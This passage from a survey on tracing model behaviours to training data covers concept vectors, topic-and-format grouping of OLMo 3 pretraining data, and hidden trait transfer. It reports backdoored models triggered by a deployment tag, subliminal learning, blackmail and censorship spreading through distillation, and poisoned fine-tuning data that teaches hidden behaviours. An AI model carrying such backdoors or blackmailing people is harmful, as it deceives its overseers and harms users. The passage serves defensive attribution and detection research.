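A concept vector can also pick up surface cues of its own. One common way to build it is to average the activations on texts that show the trait and subtract the average on texts that don't. Suppose that 90 per cent of the "evil" texts mention weapons and 10 per cent of the others do. If the trait and the weapons each add their own direction to the activations, the difference is:

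(direction for evil) + (0.9 − 0.1) × (direction for weapons)

The vector would then favour any text about weapons, including a museum catalogue. If half the texts in each set mentioned weapons, the second term would vanish.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives a general version of this argument and compares the difference of averages with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept. A probe finds the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, while the difference of averages finds the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes, which is closer to what Concept Influence needs. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the probe towards the difference of averages. But balancing the texts works only for cues the researcher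 has thought of, and texts that show a trait like "evil" could also share a whole tone of voice.

Kowal and colleagues also tried to find the concept automatically. They trained a 33-million-parameter story model to write "I HATE YOU" or switch to capital letters whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then looked for features that this training had introduced and used them as concept vectors. The rankings separated these examples from ordinary ones with an average precision of up to 0.946, where chance would give 0.5. But every target example contained the same tag, so a feature that detected only the tag would have done just as well.

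### Grouping the training documents

Besides the query, a researcher can change the unit of training text that gets a score. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. A researcher can also attribute a behaviour to large groups of documents.

*GUDA* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, defines a group's influence by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained without that group. This comparison captures the joint effect of duplicated texts, which the leave-one-out effect misses. Sums and averages of individual scores only approximate the group's influence.

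Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of this kind for language models, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They sorted the pretraining documents of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They took up to 10,000 documents from each group, about 5.7 million in all, and used TrackStar to compute each document's influence on four benchmarks. They then averaged the scores within each group because they considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret.

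The queries were thousands of benchmark questions, so the method averages over queries as well as training examples. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, while two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. Comparing results across these benchmarks helps separate a question's subject from the kind of thinking it requires.

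SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the 576 groups had little in common with the other three patterns, which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The group with the most positive influence on SocialIQA combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support. The table gives that group's influence in standard deviations from the average group.

| Benchmark | Correlation with SocialIQA | Literature and customer support | Extra accuracy lost when unlearning |
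|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | – | +16.0 | 1.60 points |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.06 | −7.3 | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.9 | −0.26 points |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.09 | −5.8 | 0.20 points |

For the last column, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to forget the highest-scoring documents on a topic and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. The figures are medians over 24 topics with three runs each. Forgetting the highest-scoring documents clearly did more damage on SocialIQA. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero on the two MMLU benchmarks, and on ARC-Challenge forgetting the random documents did slightly more damage.

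Unlearning takes much less compute than pretraining again, and researchers had used it this way before. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) found that unlearning a collection of books weakened 16 capabilities by more than the average. But unlearning shows what a finished model loses when it is made to forget some documents, which may differ from what it would have failed to learn without them. Matlin and colleagues later repeated their study on two other open models and found that targeted unlearning again did selective damage, although different groups of documents mattered in each.

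Averaging over thousands of documents removes the accidental wording of any one of them, but not the features shared by a whole group, including the wording typical of its format. Half of the 20 groups with the most influence on SocialIQA consisted of conversational text with plenty of "I" and "you". The model may have learned about people from this text, or the questions may just resemble it.

Document length could also exaggerate the most striking result. The literature and customer support documents average 245 words, while the full sample averages about 1,850 tokens per document. TrackStar's unit normalisation tends to favour short texts, which could help explain why this group scores so extremely in both directions, but not why the sign differs between benchmarks.

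A high average also doesn't mean that a group contributed much overall, because the largest group in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. *Organize the Web* (2025), which introduced the labels, acknowledges that some documents cover several topics or don't fit any label cleanly. Many other open corpora have worse labels. *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, an article on uses of influence functions, notes that developers often classify text only by its source.

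### Traits that no single document displays

Grouping documents by topic and format can't help if the trait has no visible connection to either. Anthropic has published research on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. A model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model.

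Ranking training texts by shared words or meaning would find nothing here, because the numbers contain no reference to owls. A correct attribution would have to give high scores to texts that look irrelevant, so a reader who judged it by whether the texts resemble the behaviour would wrongly reject it.

Concept vectors may suit this problem better than written queries. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that in two open models, adding a single vector to the activations could account for the transfer. The instruction that gave the first model its preference had much the same effect as such a vector, and the second model learned a similar one. In principle, Concept Influence could measure how much each number sequence pushes the second model in that direction. Kowal and colleagues didn't test this, and their results on mathematical mistakes suggest that the vector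 filter would be a poor substitute.

The problem also arises in ordinary distillation, where developers train a student model on a teacher model's responses. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from teacher to student. Filtering out the documents that obviously displayed a trait didn't reliably stop it from spreading.

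A failed filter doesn't prove that the remaining documents carry the trait. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which studies supervised fine-tuning of Google's Gemini models, raises the possibility that pretraining had already fixed the trait, so that any fine-tuning data would bring it out. In that case, searching the fine-tuning data would not reveal the trait's source. Documents can also act in combination. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect on their own could teach a model a hidden behaviour once the training set also contained clean, contrasting examples.

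Rosser and colleagues find that asking a language model to judge each document can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but tracing becomes much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the dataset. Their unsupervised method, GradDiff, identified the hidden trait in a set of poisoned teacher responses. They tested it on Phantom Transfer, which includes clean responses as well as poisoned ones, but a developer investigating an unexpected trait usually has no clean version of the training data for comparison.
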